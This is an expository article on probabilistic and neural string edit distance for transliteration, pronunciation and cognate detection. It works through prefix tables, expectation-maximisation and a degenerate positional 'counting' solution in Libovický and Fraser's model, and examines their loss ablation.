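# Positional counting shortcuts in neural sequence transduction

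## String transduction and learning from matching pairs

Sequence transduction is the task of turning a source string into a target string, such as converting a name from one alphabet to another or a written word into the sounds of its pronunciation. Engineers usually build such systems by collecting pairs of matching strings and training a model on them, in the hope that it learns the rule they had in mind when they chose the pairs. A neural network can also fit the pairs by relying on the positions of symbols instead of that rule, which is called a positional shortcut. *Neural String Edit Distance* (Libovický and Fraser, 2021) describes this shortcut most clearly, in a thought experiment. The paper's model builds on a statistical treatment of string editing from the 1990s.

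Transliteration converts text from one writing system to another. *Scripts Through Time* (Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre, 2026) describes it as a common way to help language models carry over what they learn from one language to another in a different script. The three letters of the Arabic name فرج correspond to f, r and j, but its English form is "faraj". Arabic writers often leave out short vowels, so a system has to supply both a's. One of the networks that Rosca and Breuel trained for *Sequence-to-sequence neural network models for transliteration* (2016) supplied only the first and produced "farj".

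Spelling-to-sound conversion works the same way, with sounds as the target symbols. Libovický and Fraser's example is "equal", which becomes IY K W AH L in the notation of a standard American pronouncing dictionary (IY is the vowel of "see"). Here five letters yield five sounds, but English words seldom match this neatly. Shavit (2026), in *Orthographic depth at two scales, with English also matched for lexicon size*, measured how much uncertainty about pronunciation remains once the spelling is known. Of the five languages with full results, English had the most and Finnish the least.

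### Edit operations and a single table

An edit operation is one step of a transduction that deletes a source symbol, inserts a target symbol, or substitutes one for the other. Converting فرج to "faraj" takes three substitutions and two insertions. The surname "Endler" is pronounced EH N D L ER. The transduction deletes the second E, which has no sound of its own, and changes the first E to EH and R to ER, while N, D and L stay the same.

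The classic edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, so every change counts equally. Ristad and Yianilos (1996), in *Learning String Edit Distance*, replaced this equal weighting with probabilities learned from matching pairs. Their model is a single table of probabilities that sum to 1, with one entry for deleting each source symbol, one for inserting each target symbol, one for each possible substitution, and one for an end symbol that stops the process. To generate a pair of strings, the model draws operations independently from the table until it draws the end symbol. The probability of a sequence of operations is therefore the product of the operations' table entries, and the probability of a string pair is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that produce it.

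On pronunciations from recorded telephone conversations, Ristad and Yianilos's learned edit distance had a quarter of the error rate of the edit distance with fixed weights.

But the model uses the same table in every context. The table holds one probability for E becoming EH and one for deleting E, and both apply wherever an E occurs. In "Endler", the model could delete the first E and turn the second into EH, giving N D L EH ER. This sequence of operations has exactly the same probability as the correct one, because it multiplies the same six numbers in a different order. Ristad and Yianilos themselves called the memoryless model "quite weak" from a statistical point of view, and suggested making each operation's probability depend on the last few operations or on the symbols already produced.

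### Filling the prefix table

Adding up all the sequences one by one soon becomes impractical. For "equal" and its five sounds there are already 1,683 of them, and the number grows exponentially with length. The way round this is the prefix table, α, whose cell (i, j) holds the score for turning the first i source symbols into the first j target symbols. The corner cell α(0, 0) is 1. Every other cell follows from its neighbours:

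α(i, j) = α(i, j−1) · ins(tⱼ) + α(i−1, j) · del(sᵢ) + α(i−1, j−1) · sub(sᵢ, tⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the i-th source symbol, tⱼ is the j-th target symbol, and ins, del and sub are the entries for the three operations. The formula has three terms because the last step into a cell must have been an insertion, a deletion or a substitution. Along the top and left edges, the formula omits any term that would need a cell outside the table.

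The Russian word да ("yes"), which becomes "da", is small enough to do by hand. Suppose the operation table gives 0.3 to each of the two right substitutions (д to d, а to a), 0.1 to the end symbol, and 0.05 to each of the six remaining operations. The numbers are invented, but they sum to 1 as they should. The prefix table comes out like this:

| Source so far | Target: empty | Target: d | Target: da |
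|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| д | 0.05 | 0.305 | 0.0179 |
| да | 0.0025 | 0.0179 | 0.0933 |

The middle cell can be reached by deleting д and then inserting d, by inserting d and then deleting д, or by substituting d for д, so its value is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.305. The last cell is 0.0179 × 0.05 + 0.0179 × 0.05 + 0.305 × 0.3, or about 0.0933. Thirteen edit sequences add up to this value, and the one made of two correct substitutions contributes 0.09 of the 0.0933. Ristad and Yianilos multiply the last cell by the probability of the end symbol, which gives 0.0093 for the complete pair. Libovický and Fraser leave out the end symbol and use the last cell unchanged.

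Learning the operation probabilities is harder than using given ones, since the training data contain only the two strings of each pair, not the operations between them. Ristad and Yianilos use expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting probabilities when part of the process is hidden. It needs a second table, the backward table β, whose cell (i, j) holds the probability of producing everything after the first i source symbols and the first j target symbols. The share of a pair's probability that runs through a given operation is α before the operation, times the operation's own probability, times β after it, divided by the pair's total. For д to d in the example, this is 0.3 × 0.305 / 0.0933, or 98%. The expectation step adds up these shares over all the training pairs, as if they were counts. The maximisation step divides each count by the grand total to get the new operation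 table. One round on da alone increases the probabilities of the two correct substitutions from 0.30 to about 0.32, cuts those of each insertion and deletion from 0.05 to about 0.006, and raises the probability of the complete pair from 0.0093 to 0.034. Each round either increases the probability of the training data or leaves the table as it was. The method is still in use; Shavit, for example, ran eight rounds of it to align letters with sounds in twelve languages.

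### When a network supplies the probabilities

Libovický and Fraser keep the recursion but replace the fixed operation table with a small neural network. At each cell, the network takes a vector for the source symbol and a vector for the target symbol, and outputs a probability distribution over operations. The α and β tables are still used to estimate which operations were probably used. Training now adjusts the network's weights by gradient descent to bring its distribution at each cell closer to that estimate.

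The change matters for two reasons. First, the same operation can now have different probabilities at different places in a string, as "Endler" required. Second, the old model used a single distribution for all operations throughout the string, so making one more likely made others less likely. The network produces a separate distribution at every cell, each summing to 1, so a high probability in one cell need not lower the probabilities in the next.

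How the network can use this freedom depends on what its input vectors contain. In the simplest case, each symbol has one vector, a list of numbers (256 in Libovický and Fraser's models) that training adjusts along with the network's other parameters. Symbols that behave alike can end up with similar vectors, whereas the old table treated each symbol separately.

A contextual representation is a vector for a symbol that also carries information about its neighbours or its position. The two E's of "Endler" then have different vectors, so the network can pronounce one and delete the other. Libovický and Fraser produced such vectors with a convolutional network, which combines each symbol with those next to it; a recurrent network, which processes the string in order and keeps a running summary; and a transformer, which relies on attention. On English spelling-to-sound conversion, the recurrent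 version lowered the character error rate (the number of edits needed to correct the output, divided by the length of the right answer) from 20.9% with plain symbol vectors to 7.8%.

Attention is a way of mixing information between symbols at any distance. From each symbol's vector the network computes a query, a key and a value. The match between one symbol's query and another's key determines how much of the second symbol's value goes into the first symbol's new vector:

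Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of the whole string, d is the length of a query, and the softmax function turns the match scores into weights that sum to 1. In the transduction version of Libovický and Fraser's model, the vector of the latest target symbol also provides a query over the whole source string, so the choice of the next operation can depend on any part of that string.

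The attention formula does not refer to order. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves that, as a result, shuffling the input shuffles the output in the same way. Attention alone would therefore give each letter of "listen" the same vector as the same letter of "silent". To distinguish them, a model needs a position encoding, which represents each symbol's position.

An absolute encoding does this by index, adding to each symbol's vector a second vector that depends only on the symbol's position in the sequence. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, tried both learned position vectors and fixed ones built from sine and cosine waves, with nearly identical results.

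A relative encoding works inside the attention step and makes the match between two symbols depend on the distance between them. One early design, which Li describes in *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), learns a separate vector for each distance up to a cut-off and adds it to the key. Rotary encoding instead rotates each query and key through an angle proportional to its index, so position affects the match only through the difference between the two indices. According to Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues in *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026), rotary encoding has become the default.

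Even the encoder that Libovický and Fraser call context-free adds a learned position vector to each of its plain symbol vectors. All four of their encoders could therefore use a symbol's position.

### What the training pairs leave open

The likelihood of a model is the probability it assigns to the training data. If the pairs are independent, this is a product with one factor per pair, and maximising likelihood means choosing the table entries or network weights that make the product as large as possible. In practice, one minimises the sum of the factors' negative logarithms, which is equivalent. The intended rule does not appear in the product, so it affects training only through the pairs the designer picked to illustrate it.

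Even in the older statistical setting, a model can reach high likelihood without learning a sensible rule. Shavit's aligner cuts words into chunks of spelling and matches each with a chunk of sound. If a chunk may hold several letters and several sounds, EM drifts towards treating whole words as single chunks, because multiplying fewer probabilities tends to give a larger product. The resulting model has memorised a word list and can't handle new words. Shavit had to rule such chunks out by hand.

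The result of EM also depends on its starting values. Ristad and Yianilos consider a model trained on the single pair "abb" and "cc". EM may settle on deleting a and turning every b into c, which gives the pair a probability of 4/27. It may instead settle on turning a into c, turning one b into c and deleting the other b, which gives a probability of 2/27. No small change to the table improves either solution. In their experience, such local optima do little harm once the training set is large enough.

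A bigger training set helps less when two rules agree on everything in it. Romanisation is a good example because there is more than one accepted way to do it. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (Ebing, Keller and Glavaš, 2026) compared two widely used tools, one limited to plain ASCII letters and the other built on published standards that use diacritics. For Russian, even the published standards differ. The composer's name Чайковский is Chaĭkovskiĭ in the American library system (ALA-LC) and Čajkovskij under the international standard ISO 9, but Москва is Moskva and Иван is Ivan in both. If a designer wants ISO 9 but trains only on words like Москва and Иван, the training pairs fit ALA-LC just as well, and a model that has learned either standard can reach the same likelihood. Adding a thousand more words of this kind would not distinguish the standards, because the training set needs a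 word on which they differ, such as one containing ч.

Real training sets leave much more undetermined. Rosca and Breuel released Arabic-to-English data that Libovický and Fraser later split, giving 12,877 training pairs over 47 source symbols. The average source name has six letters, and 47 symbols allow about 10.8 billion strings of that length. Hardly any of those strings are names, but the likelihood depends only on what a model does with the 12,877 pairs. Some of the pairs are also poor evidence for any general rule. Rosca and Breuel warn that transliteration data contain many exceptional words that a model probably cannot learn, and that a name often has several acceptable spellings, of which the data usually record only one.

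## A toy transliteration problem and a solution that only counts

In an appendix to their paper, Libovický and Fraser set out a transliteration problem small enough to check by hand. The source alphabet is A, B, C and the target alphabet is a, b, c. The intended rule has three parts:

- Delete a B at the beginning of the string.
- Turn a run of As into a single a.
- Turn every other B into b, and every C into c.

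In BAAC, the initial B disappears, the two As become one a, and C becomes c, so the output is ac. Likewise, BCB becomes cb and CAABB becomes cabb.

### Why a single operation table fails

Ristad and Yianilos's operation table can easily represent the part about other Bs and Cs with high probabilities for turning B into b and C into c. The other two parts depend on a symbol's surroundings, and Libovický and Fraser point out that the table does not record whether a B comes at the beginning or an A is the first of its run.

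For the initial B, no numbers in the table can make cb, the correct target for BCB, more probable than bc. As with "Endler", reordering the operations in an edit sequence doesn't change its probability. Because BCB reads the same backwards, reversing an edit sequence that turns it into cb gives one that turns it into bc. So every edit sequence for cb has a partner for bc with the same probability, and the two totals are equal. Suppose the table gives 1/3 each to deleting B, turning B into b and turning C into c. Each B is then kept or deleted regardless of its position, and the targets cb, bc, bcb and c each have probability 1/27. Other numbers can make bcb or c more probable than cb and bc, which remain tied.

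Runs of As lead to a different conflict. This comparison counts only edit sequences that turn each A into a or delete it, and that turn C into c. AAA should become a. Any one of the three As can survive, so three sequences produce a, each with one substitution and two deletions. Three sequences also produce the wrong target aa, each with two substitutions and one deletion. The right target is therefore more probable than aa only if the table makes deleting an A more probable than turning it into a. But in ACA the two As belong to separate runs, so the right target is aca. It is more probable than ac only if turning an A into a is more probable than deleting it, so no table can satisfy both conditions.

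Contextual representations remove these obstacles, because the vector for an initial B can differ from the vector for a later one. A model can also make this distinction without a neural network. In *Stochastic Contextual Edit Distance and Probabilistic FSTs*, Cotterell, Peng and Eisner (2014) make the probability of each edit operation depend on a few neighbouring symbols. Their model reads the source from left to right. At each step it deletes the next source symbol, replaces it with a target symbol, or inserts a target symbol. With the toy target alphabet, this gives seven options. A special marker before the first symbol identifies the beginning of the string.

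One symbol of context to the left is enough to solve the toy problem. The model deletes a B that follows the start marker, deletes an A that follows another A, and replaces every other symbol with its lower-case counterpart. If each of these choices has probability 1, then BAAC becomes ac with probability 1, and every other target has probability 0.

Cotterell and colleagues tested their model on a real problem that resembles the rule about runs. They trained it to correct misspelled words from tweets, using up to 6,000 pairs of misspellings and corrections. One pair was "feeel" and "feel", from which a contextual model learns that deleting an e is more probable next to another e. The contextual models that shared what they learned between similar contexts gave the right spelling much more probability than the model without context, and their lead grew with more training data.

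### Comparing two indices

A neural network with contextual representations could learn the three rules. Libovický and Fraser observe that it could also fit the training pairs without them, because "it can learn to count the positions in the string". In this counting solution, the operation that leads into cell (i, j) of the prefix table depends only on how the source index i compares with the target index j:

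- If i = j, substitute tⱼ for sᵢ with probability 1.
- If i > j, delete sᵢ with probability 1.
- If i < j, insert tⱼ with probability 1.

The table below applies this to two string pairs. BAAC and ac match under the intended rule, but BAAC and bb do not. The columns for a and ac belong to the matching pair, the columns for b and bb belong to the other pair, and both pairs share the column for the empty target. Each cell shows its value and the operation that leads into it.

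| Source so far | Empty | a | ac | b | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 1 (insert a) | 1 (insert c) | 1 (insert b) | 1 (insert b) |
| B | 1 (delete B) | 1 (B→a) | 1 (insert c) | 1 (B→b) | 1 (insert b) |
| BA | 1 (delete A) | 1 (delete A) | 1 (A→c) | 1 (delete A) | 1 (A→b) |
| BAA | 1 (delete A) | 1 (delete A) | 1 (delete A) | 1 (delete A) | 1 (delete A) |
| BAAC | 1 (delete C) | 1 (delete C) | 1 (delete C) | 1 (delete C) | 1 (delete C) |

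Both pairs end with probability 1. For BAAC and ac, tracing the operations back from the last cell gives the edit sequence B to a, A to c, delete A, delete C. This produces the right target from the wrong symbols, and the C that should have produced the c is deleted. For BAAC and bb, the sequence is B to b, A to b, delete A, delete C. Both sequences are two substitutions followed by two deletions because the targets have the same length.

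The counting solution does not depend on the particular strings. It substitutes symbol for symbol until the shorter string runs out, then deletes the rest of the source or inserts the rest of the target. Every factor in the product is 1, so BAAC gets probability 1 when paired with any of the 120 non-empty targets of up to four symbols over the letters a, b and c.

In the printed rules, Libovický and Fraser write that the model deletes when i < j and inserts when i > j, which swaps the two cases, apparently by mistake. For BAAC and ac, the last cell is (4, 2), so the printed conditions lead back through two insertions to (4, 0), on the edge of the table. Only deletions can reach that cell, and the printed conditions give deletion probability 0 there, so its value is 0. (The paper's pseudocode leaves the edge cells at 0 in any case.) Every pair of unequal length would then get probability 0.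 With the two cases exchanged, as above, every pair of non-empty strings gets probability 1 even if the edge cells stay at 0, so the argument stands.

### What the network has to output

The thought experiment concerns the version of the model that receives two complete strings and classifies them as a match if the value in the last cell is above a threshold. Libovický and Fraser used this version to detect cognates, words in different languages with a common origin.

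At each cell, the matching version chooses among only four outputs: insert, delete, substitute and non-match. The last is for cases where no edit operation on the current symbols is plausible. A network that had learned the three rules could use the non-match output to keep wrong pairs at 0. Its prefix tables would look like this:

| Source so far | Empty | a | ac | b | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
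| empty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BA | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BAA | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BAAC | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A cell contains 1 exactly when the rules turn its part of the source into its part of the target. B alone becomes the empty string, BA and BAA both become a, and BAAC becomes ac. The counting solution never uses the non-match output, so it gives BAAC the same score with ac as with bb, and no threshold can separate the two pairs.

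Libovický and Fraser argue that a longer list of outputs, with a separate entry for every substitution, insertion and deletion as in the old operation table, would not help. The network could choose the kind of operation by position and use the symbols' vectors only to find the matching entry in the list. It would then give probability 1 to "B to a" when the target has an a there, and to "B to b" when the target has a b. This was part of their reason for cutting the list to four.

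The transduction version of the model is more constrained because it has to predict the next target symbol before seeing it. The candidates a, b and c share one distribution, so the network can't assign probability 1 to both a and b as the first symbol. Comparing indices could still determine whether to substitute or insert, but not which symbol to write.

### Shared and separate probability budgets

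The counting solution needs more than a network that can track positions. It also needs a model in which BAAC can have probability 1 with two different targets at once, and in most models of string editing this is impossible. They differ in which probabilities have to sum to 1:

| How the model normalises | What sums to 1 | Highest possible probability of the intended edit sequence for BAAC and ac | Can ac and bb both get 1? |
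|---|---|---|---|
| One shared table | All operations and the end symbol | 1/256, ignoring the end symbol | No |
| Per source symbol | The options when that symbol comes next | 1/4 | No |
| Per context | The options in that context | 1 | No |
| Per cell | The operations that lead into that cell | 1 | Yes |

With the toy alphabets, the shared table of Ristad and Yianilos has 16 entries: three deletions, three insertions, nine substitutions and the end symbol. The intended edit sequence for BAAC and ac uses four different entries to delete B, turn A into a, delete A and turn C into c. Their probabilities sum to at most 1, so their product is largest when each is 1/4, which limits the sequence's probability to (1/4)⁴, or 1/256. With the end symbol as a fifth factor, the limit is (1/5)⁵, or 1/3,125.

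Either A can be the one that survives, so two edit sequences follow the intended rule, and together they can reach 1/128. A wrong sequence that turns B into a, deletes both As and turns C into c can be more probable, because it uses only three different entries. If the table gives 1/2 to deleting A and 1/4 to each of the other two, the sequence's probability is 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4, or 1/64. Because the entries' probabilities must sum to 1, the table favours edit sequences that repeat an operation, whether or not they follow the rule. Even a table trained on a single pair has to divide its probability this way, which is why the best table for "abb" and "cc" reached only 4/27.

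Different string pairs also share the probability budget. Ristad and Yianilos prove that the probabilities of all possible string pairs sum to 1, as long as the end symbol has a probability above 0. Any probability given to the pair BAAC and ac is therefore unavailable to the pair BAAC and bb. They define the distance between two strings as the negative logarithm of the pair's probability. If one pair had distance 0, all the others would have infinite distance, so this definition rules out the counting solution, in which every pair has distance 0.

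This is also why the older method could learn from matching pairs alone. None of the toy training pairs is direct evidence against turning B into c. But all the operations share a fixed total probability, and the ones that explain the pairs well leave less for the rest. Libovický and Fraser give turning B into c as an example of an operation that becomes improbable for this reason.

Because all edit operations share a single probability budget, a table that gives a high probability to leaving one symbol unchanged cannot do the same for many others. In *Learning Stochastic Edit Distance*, Oncina and Sebban (2006) call this "an awkward dependence" between edit operations. They also showed that the learned table depends on how common each source symbol is. They wrote down a table over four letters, used it to generate target strings for up to 4,000 source strings, and ran Ristad and Yianilos's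 algorithm on the resulting pairs. The algorithm came close to the original table only when the source letters occurred with the frequencies that the table implied. With other frequencies, the error remained large however many strings they added.

Oncina and Sebban therefore gave each source symbol its own distribution over the possible edits when it comes next. In the same kind of test, this version's error approached 0 whatever the letter frequencies. In the toy problem, the model can now delete B with probability 1 and turn C into c with probability 1, since these edits no longer share a distribution. It still has to split the probability for A between turning it into a and deleting it. With 1/2 for each, the intended edit sequence has probability 1/4, and ac gets 1/2 in total. The targets aac and c get 1/4 each, which leaves nothing for bb. These probabilities work only for BAAC, because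 a model that always deletes B fails on CB.

The contextual model of Cotterell and colleagues removes this last compromise, since an A after another A has a different distribution from an A after a B. It can give the intended edit sequence probability 1. But the probabilities of each source string's possible targets still sum to 1, so if BAAC becomes ac with probability 1, it must become bb with probability 0. Context-dependent operations are therefore not enough to allow the counting solution.

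The three earlier models divide probability among the operations that could come next, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. Libovický and Fraser's neural model instead uses a softmax that normalises over the operations leading into a cell. Each cell's value is then a weighted average of its three neighbours' values, with weights that sum to at most 1, so it can never exceed 1. It equals 1 whenever all the weight goes to a neighbour whose value is 1.

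A cell can pass its full value to several other cells at once. In the counting table for BAAC and ac, the cell for B and a contains 1. It passes this 1 to the cell on its right by inserting c, to the cell below by deleting A, and to the cell diagonally below by turning A into c. Each operation has probability 1 because each leads into a different cell and belongs to a different distribution. In the earlier models, the three operations would have had to share a total probability of 1.

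The same applies across string pairs. The network computes the distributions for BAAC and bb with the same weights as those for BAAC and ac, but nothing constrains the probabilities of the two pairs to a fixed sum. A high probability for one pair therefore doesn't require a low probability for the other, and training on matching pairs no longer automatically lowers the probability of wrong ones.

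If the training set contains only matching pairs, a network that follows the three rules and a network that counts can both give every pair probability 1, which is the highest possible likelihood. They differ on non-matching pairs such as BAAC and bb, which are missing from the training set. Libovický and Fraser therefore added a loss that also uses non-matching pairs, although in their tests the model reached a good solution without it.

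## Whether training by likelihood leads to the counting solution

The counting solution reaches the highest possible likelihood on any set of matching pairs, but so do other solutions, and training may stop at one of those. For training by likelihood to end in the counting solution, four premises have to hold:

1. The network can read the positions of symbols.
2. Matching and non-matching pairs do not share a fixed total of probability.
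3. The training data contain only matching pairs.
4. Optimisation reaches the counting solution and not some other one.

Libovický and Fraser's matching model has no shared total, because it normalises separately in every cell. The other premises need closer examination.

### How little the network has to learn

Every version of the model can read positions, even the one with the "context-free" encoder. Comparing two positions is also an easy computation. Before the softmax, the network produces a raw score for each output, and the softmax gives almost all the probability to an output whose score is well ahead of the others. For cell (i, j), these scores are enough:

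- Delete: 20 × (i − j)
- Insert: 20 × (j − i)
- Substitute: 10
- Non-match: 0

When the indices are equal, substitution leads by 10 and gets a probability above 0.999. When i is larger, deletion leads by at least 10, and when j is larger, insertion does. With these scores, BAAC gets a probability above 0.999 with both ac and bb. The scores depend only on the difference between the indices, so each position vector needs only one number that grows steadily with the index, though training would still have to produce it.

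Giving every pair probability 1 takes even less. Suppose a network never uses the non-match output and, along the edges of the prefix table, always chooses the only possible operation. Every edge cell then contains 1. Each remaining cell is a weighted average of three neighbours with weights that sum to 1, so filling in the table from the corner gives 1 everywhere, whatever the weights are. (If the code leaves the edge cells at 0, as in the paper's pseudocode, the same argument applies one row and one column further in.)

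A network that gives each operation a probability of one third in every cell away from the edges therefore also assigns probability 1 to every pair. It only has to recognise the edges and doesn't compare positions. The counting solution is one of many degenerate solutions, which all give every pair probability 1. Removing the position encoding could prevent counting but would leave many of the others available.

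Libovický and Fraser describe a general problem with using expectation-maximisation as the only objective. The network, they write, would put all its probability on plausible operations and "find a high-probability derivation for any string pair".

### What the expectation-maximisation loss rewards

At each cell, the expectation-maximisation loss measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's output and an expected distribution, instead of maximising the last cell directly. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are the same. As in the older method, an operation's expected count is the product of α before the operation, the operation's probability, and β after it. Libovický and Fraser divide the three operations' counts by their sum to get the expected distribution. The non-match output always has an expected probability of 0.

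For BAAC and ac, the prefix table has eight cells away from the edges. The counting path goes through four of them, substituting into (1, 1) and (2, 2) and deleting into (3, 2) and (4, 2). In each of these four cells, one operation has an expected count of 1 × 1 × 1 and the others have 0. The expected distribution matches the network's output, so the loss is 0 and training does not move the network away from counting.

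The network assigns probability 0 to every path from the other four cells to the end of the table, so their β is 0. All three counts in each of these cells are also 0, and dividing them by their sum means dividing 0 by 0. Ristad and Yianilos's algorithm avoids this problem because it divides each count by the probability of the whole pair, so a cell off the path adds nothing. It also skips any pair whose probability is 0.

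For the neural loss, the result depends on how the code does the division. Plain division gives an undefined value that can ruin the network's weights at the next update. If the code adds a tiny constant to the divisor, the expected distribution is 0 for every output. The loss may then also be 0, or it may push the network to spread its probability evenly, depending on the order of the two distributions in the divergence and how the code handles the logarithm of 0.

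A softmax never outputs exactly 0, except through rounding. β multiplies all three counts in a cell, so it cancels whenever it is above 0. A cell that the best edit sequences never visit then affects the loss as much as a cell on the main path. In the older method, β reduces the unvisited cell's influence.

This has an unwelcome effect on a network that follows the three rules of the toy problem. In the cell of BAAC and ac where the source so far is B and the target so far is a, the right output is non-match, because the rules turn B alone into the empty string. The table below compares three networks at this cell, listing their probabilities for insert, delete, substitute and non-match, in that order. In every cell, the counting network and the rule-following network each assign probability 0.97 to their preferred output and 0.01 to each of the others. The third network assigns 0.33 to each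 operation and 0.01 to non-match, except along the edges, where it assigns 0.97 to the only possible operation.

| Network | Output | Expected distribution | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.01, 0.01, 0.97, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98, 0 | 0.01 |
| Equal thirds | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.01 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.34, 0 | 0.01 |
| The three rules | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.97 | 0.49, 0.005, 0.505, 0 | 3.9 |

(The losses use natural logarithms and measure the divergence of the expected distribution from the output. Libovický and Fraser print the opposite order, which would make the loss infinite whenever the non-match output has any probability at all.)

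The loss is almost 0 for the two degenerate networks and large for the one that follows the rules. The degenerate networks' remaining loss comes only from the 0.01 they still give to non-match. Training with this loss on matching pairs alone therefore pushes the network towards degenerate solutions by driving the non-match output to 0. Once every cell contains 1, the loss is the same for counting, equal thirds and any other member of the family.

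A network could avoid this penalty and still reject wrong pairs if it used the non-match output only for pairs that fail as a whole. It would never use that output for BAAC and ac, but would use it for BAAC and bb. This would require contextual representations with information about the entire strings. Training on matching pairs does not reward learning this distinction.

### Non-matching pairs and the non-match output

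Libovický and Fraser's remedy has two parts. One is a binary cross-entropy loss on the last cell of the prefix table, which they compute for matching and non-matching pairs alike. If α is the value in the last cell, the loss is

- −log α for a matching pair
- −log(1 − α) for a non-matching pair

The counting network in the table above gives BAAC a score of about 0.96 whether it is paired with ac or bb. Its loss is 0.04 on the matching pair and 3.2 on the non-matching one. As the score approaches 1, the loss on the matching pair goes to 0 and the loss on the non-matching pair grows without limit, so a network that gives every pair probability 1 no longer minimises the training loss.

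For each matching pair in their cognate data, Libovický and Fraser sampled ten non-matching pairs. A network that gives every pair the same score does best with a score of 1/11, which gives an average loss of 0.30. A network has to distinguish between pairs to get a lower loss.

Adding non-matching pairs to the old training method would not have the same effect, because expectation-maximisation treats every pair as a match. Ristad and Yianilos ran into a mild form of this problem in one experiment, where they trained on every combination of a word's listed and recorded pronunciations, including some quite dissimilar pairs. When the listed pronunciations came from the training recordings, the best version of the learned distance misidentified 62.0% of words, compared with 61.9% for the edit distance with fixed weights. They attributed the poor result to the dissimilar pairs.

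The other part of the remedy is the non-match output. If the model had only the three edit operations, their probabilities would sum to 1 in every cell, and with 1s along the edges every pair would score 1 regardless of its symbols. Training with the cross-entropy loss could then change the score only by changing the edges. Probability assigned to the non-match output does not pass into any cell, so it lowers the score. A non-match probability of 0.99 in the last cell limits the pair's score to 0.01.

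That last property allows a partial shortcut. A network with contextual representations could select its operations by counting in every cell except the last, and use the last cell to determine whether the strings match. For BAAC and ac, it would substitute twice and delete twice. For BAAC and bb, it would substitute twice, delete once and then output non-match. It would classify both pairs correctly with edit operations unrelated to the rules.

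Non-matching pairs don't make positions useless either. A model that uses only positions must give the same score to any two pairs with the same source length and target length, so it can't separate (BAAC, ac) from (BAAC, bb). But it can reject (BAAC, bbbb) if matching targets are usually shorter. Non-matching pairs provide the most evidence against a positional solution when their lengths are typical of matching pairs.

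### The cognate-detection ablation

Libovický and Fraser ran an ablation on their losses for cognate detection, removing individual losses to find out how much each contributed. The data contained 9,855 phonetically spelled words from 43 Indo-European languages, sorted into 2,158 groups of common origin, which gave about 1.5 million training pairs.

They measured performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted pairs that really are cognates) with recall (the share of cognates that the model accepts). One pair in eleven is a cognate pair, so a model that accepts every pair has an F1 of 16.7 out of 100. A strictly degenerate model gives all pairs the same score, so it can only accept every pair or reject every pair and find no cognates.

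Another neural model in the comparison, STANCE, aligns learned symbol vectors. It scored near this level, between 15.9 and 16.7, on a second dataset, which covers Austro-Asiatic languages. The probabilities in Ristad and Yianilos's operation table must sum to a fixed total, which rules out the degenerate solution, but the table still scored only 32.8 on the Indo-European data.

With a recurrent encoder, Libovický and Fraser's full model reached 97.1, and taking out either loss cost about one point. Libovický and Fraser published the paper at a workshop in 2022, and an earlier version reports the same ablation with a deep convolutional encoder, where the cross-entropy loss made a much bigger difference:

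| Training loss | F1, recurrent encoder | F1, deep convolutional encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| Without binary cross-entropy | 96.1 | 79.4 |
| Without expectation-maximisation | 96.3 | 95.2 |

Libovický and Fraser comment that binary cross-entropy is the more important of the two. The recurrent model still reached an F1 of 96.1 without it, so it was not strictly degenerate. This result may also show that training on matching pairs alone avoids the degenerate solution, but that depends on which pairs the model was trained on.

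The paper is unclear about whether training included non-matching pairs. It says the expectation-maximisation loss "works remarkably well given that it was trained on positive examples only", which suggests a run without non-matching pairs. But the appendix on training settings lists three main losses for string matching, each with a weight of 1.0: expectation-maximisation, binary cross-entropy and a "non-matching negative log-likelihood". The name of the third suggests it teaches the network to use the non-match output on non-matching pairs. The ablation table lists only the other two as removed.

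If the third loss stayed in place, the run without binary cross-entropy still learned from non-matching pairs, so its result is not evidence about training on matching pairs alone. The 96.1 is easier to explain if the third loss did stay. On matching pairs, the expectation-maximisation loss only lowers the probability of the non-match output, so it is hard to see how the network would learn to reject pairs so accurately without another loss.

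If the run really used matching pairs only, the result is more surprising, but F1 still doesn't measure how far the model is from the degenerate solution. F1 depends on whether a threshold can separate the scores of cognates from those of other pairs, not on how high the scores are. A model that gave cognates 0.99 and all other pairs 0.97 would have a perfect F1 despite being very close to the degenerate solution. Libovický and Fraser chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on labelled validation pairs, including non-matching ones, so they could have placed it in even a small gap like this.

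They also checked performance on the validation data every 50 updates. If it had not improved in two checks in a row, they reduced the learning rate by 30%, and they stopped training after ten reductions. If a run began to drift towards the degenerate solution, its validation performance would stop improving and the updates would soon become smaller. By the tenth reduction, the learning rate would be below 3% of its starting value. Most runs converged before completing one pass through the training data, which is about 2,900 updates for the Indo-European languages. Under this schedule, training can stop while a network is still far from a solution that longer training would reach.

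The degenerate optimum certainly exists, but the ablation does not show whether training on matching pairs would reach it. A direct test would train on matching pairs with no other loss, for a number of updates fixed in advance, and then report the scores of non-matching pairs themselves. To detect counting in particular, it would also have to record which operations the network used, because a high score for BAAC and bb could come from equal thirds as well as from comparing indices, and F1 does not distinguish the two. The ablation has little bearing on the more general question of which solutions gradient descent tends to reach among those that fit equally well.

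### When the next target symbol is hidden

In transliteration and spelling-to-sound conversion, the model must produce the target string from left to right. Libovický and Fraser give this version separate outputs for inserting and for substituting each target symbol, and leave out the non-match output. They also add a loss for predicting the next symbol. At each target position, the model averages its predictions over the source positions, and the loss is the negative log of the probability that this average gives to the correct symbol.

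The possible next symbols share a single probability distribution, so raising the probability of the right target now lowers that of the wrong ones, as it did in the older models. This means that training on matching pairs alone can teach the network which targets are wrong.

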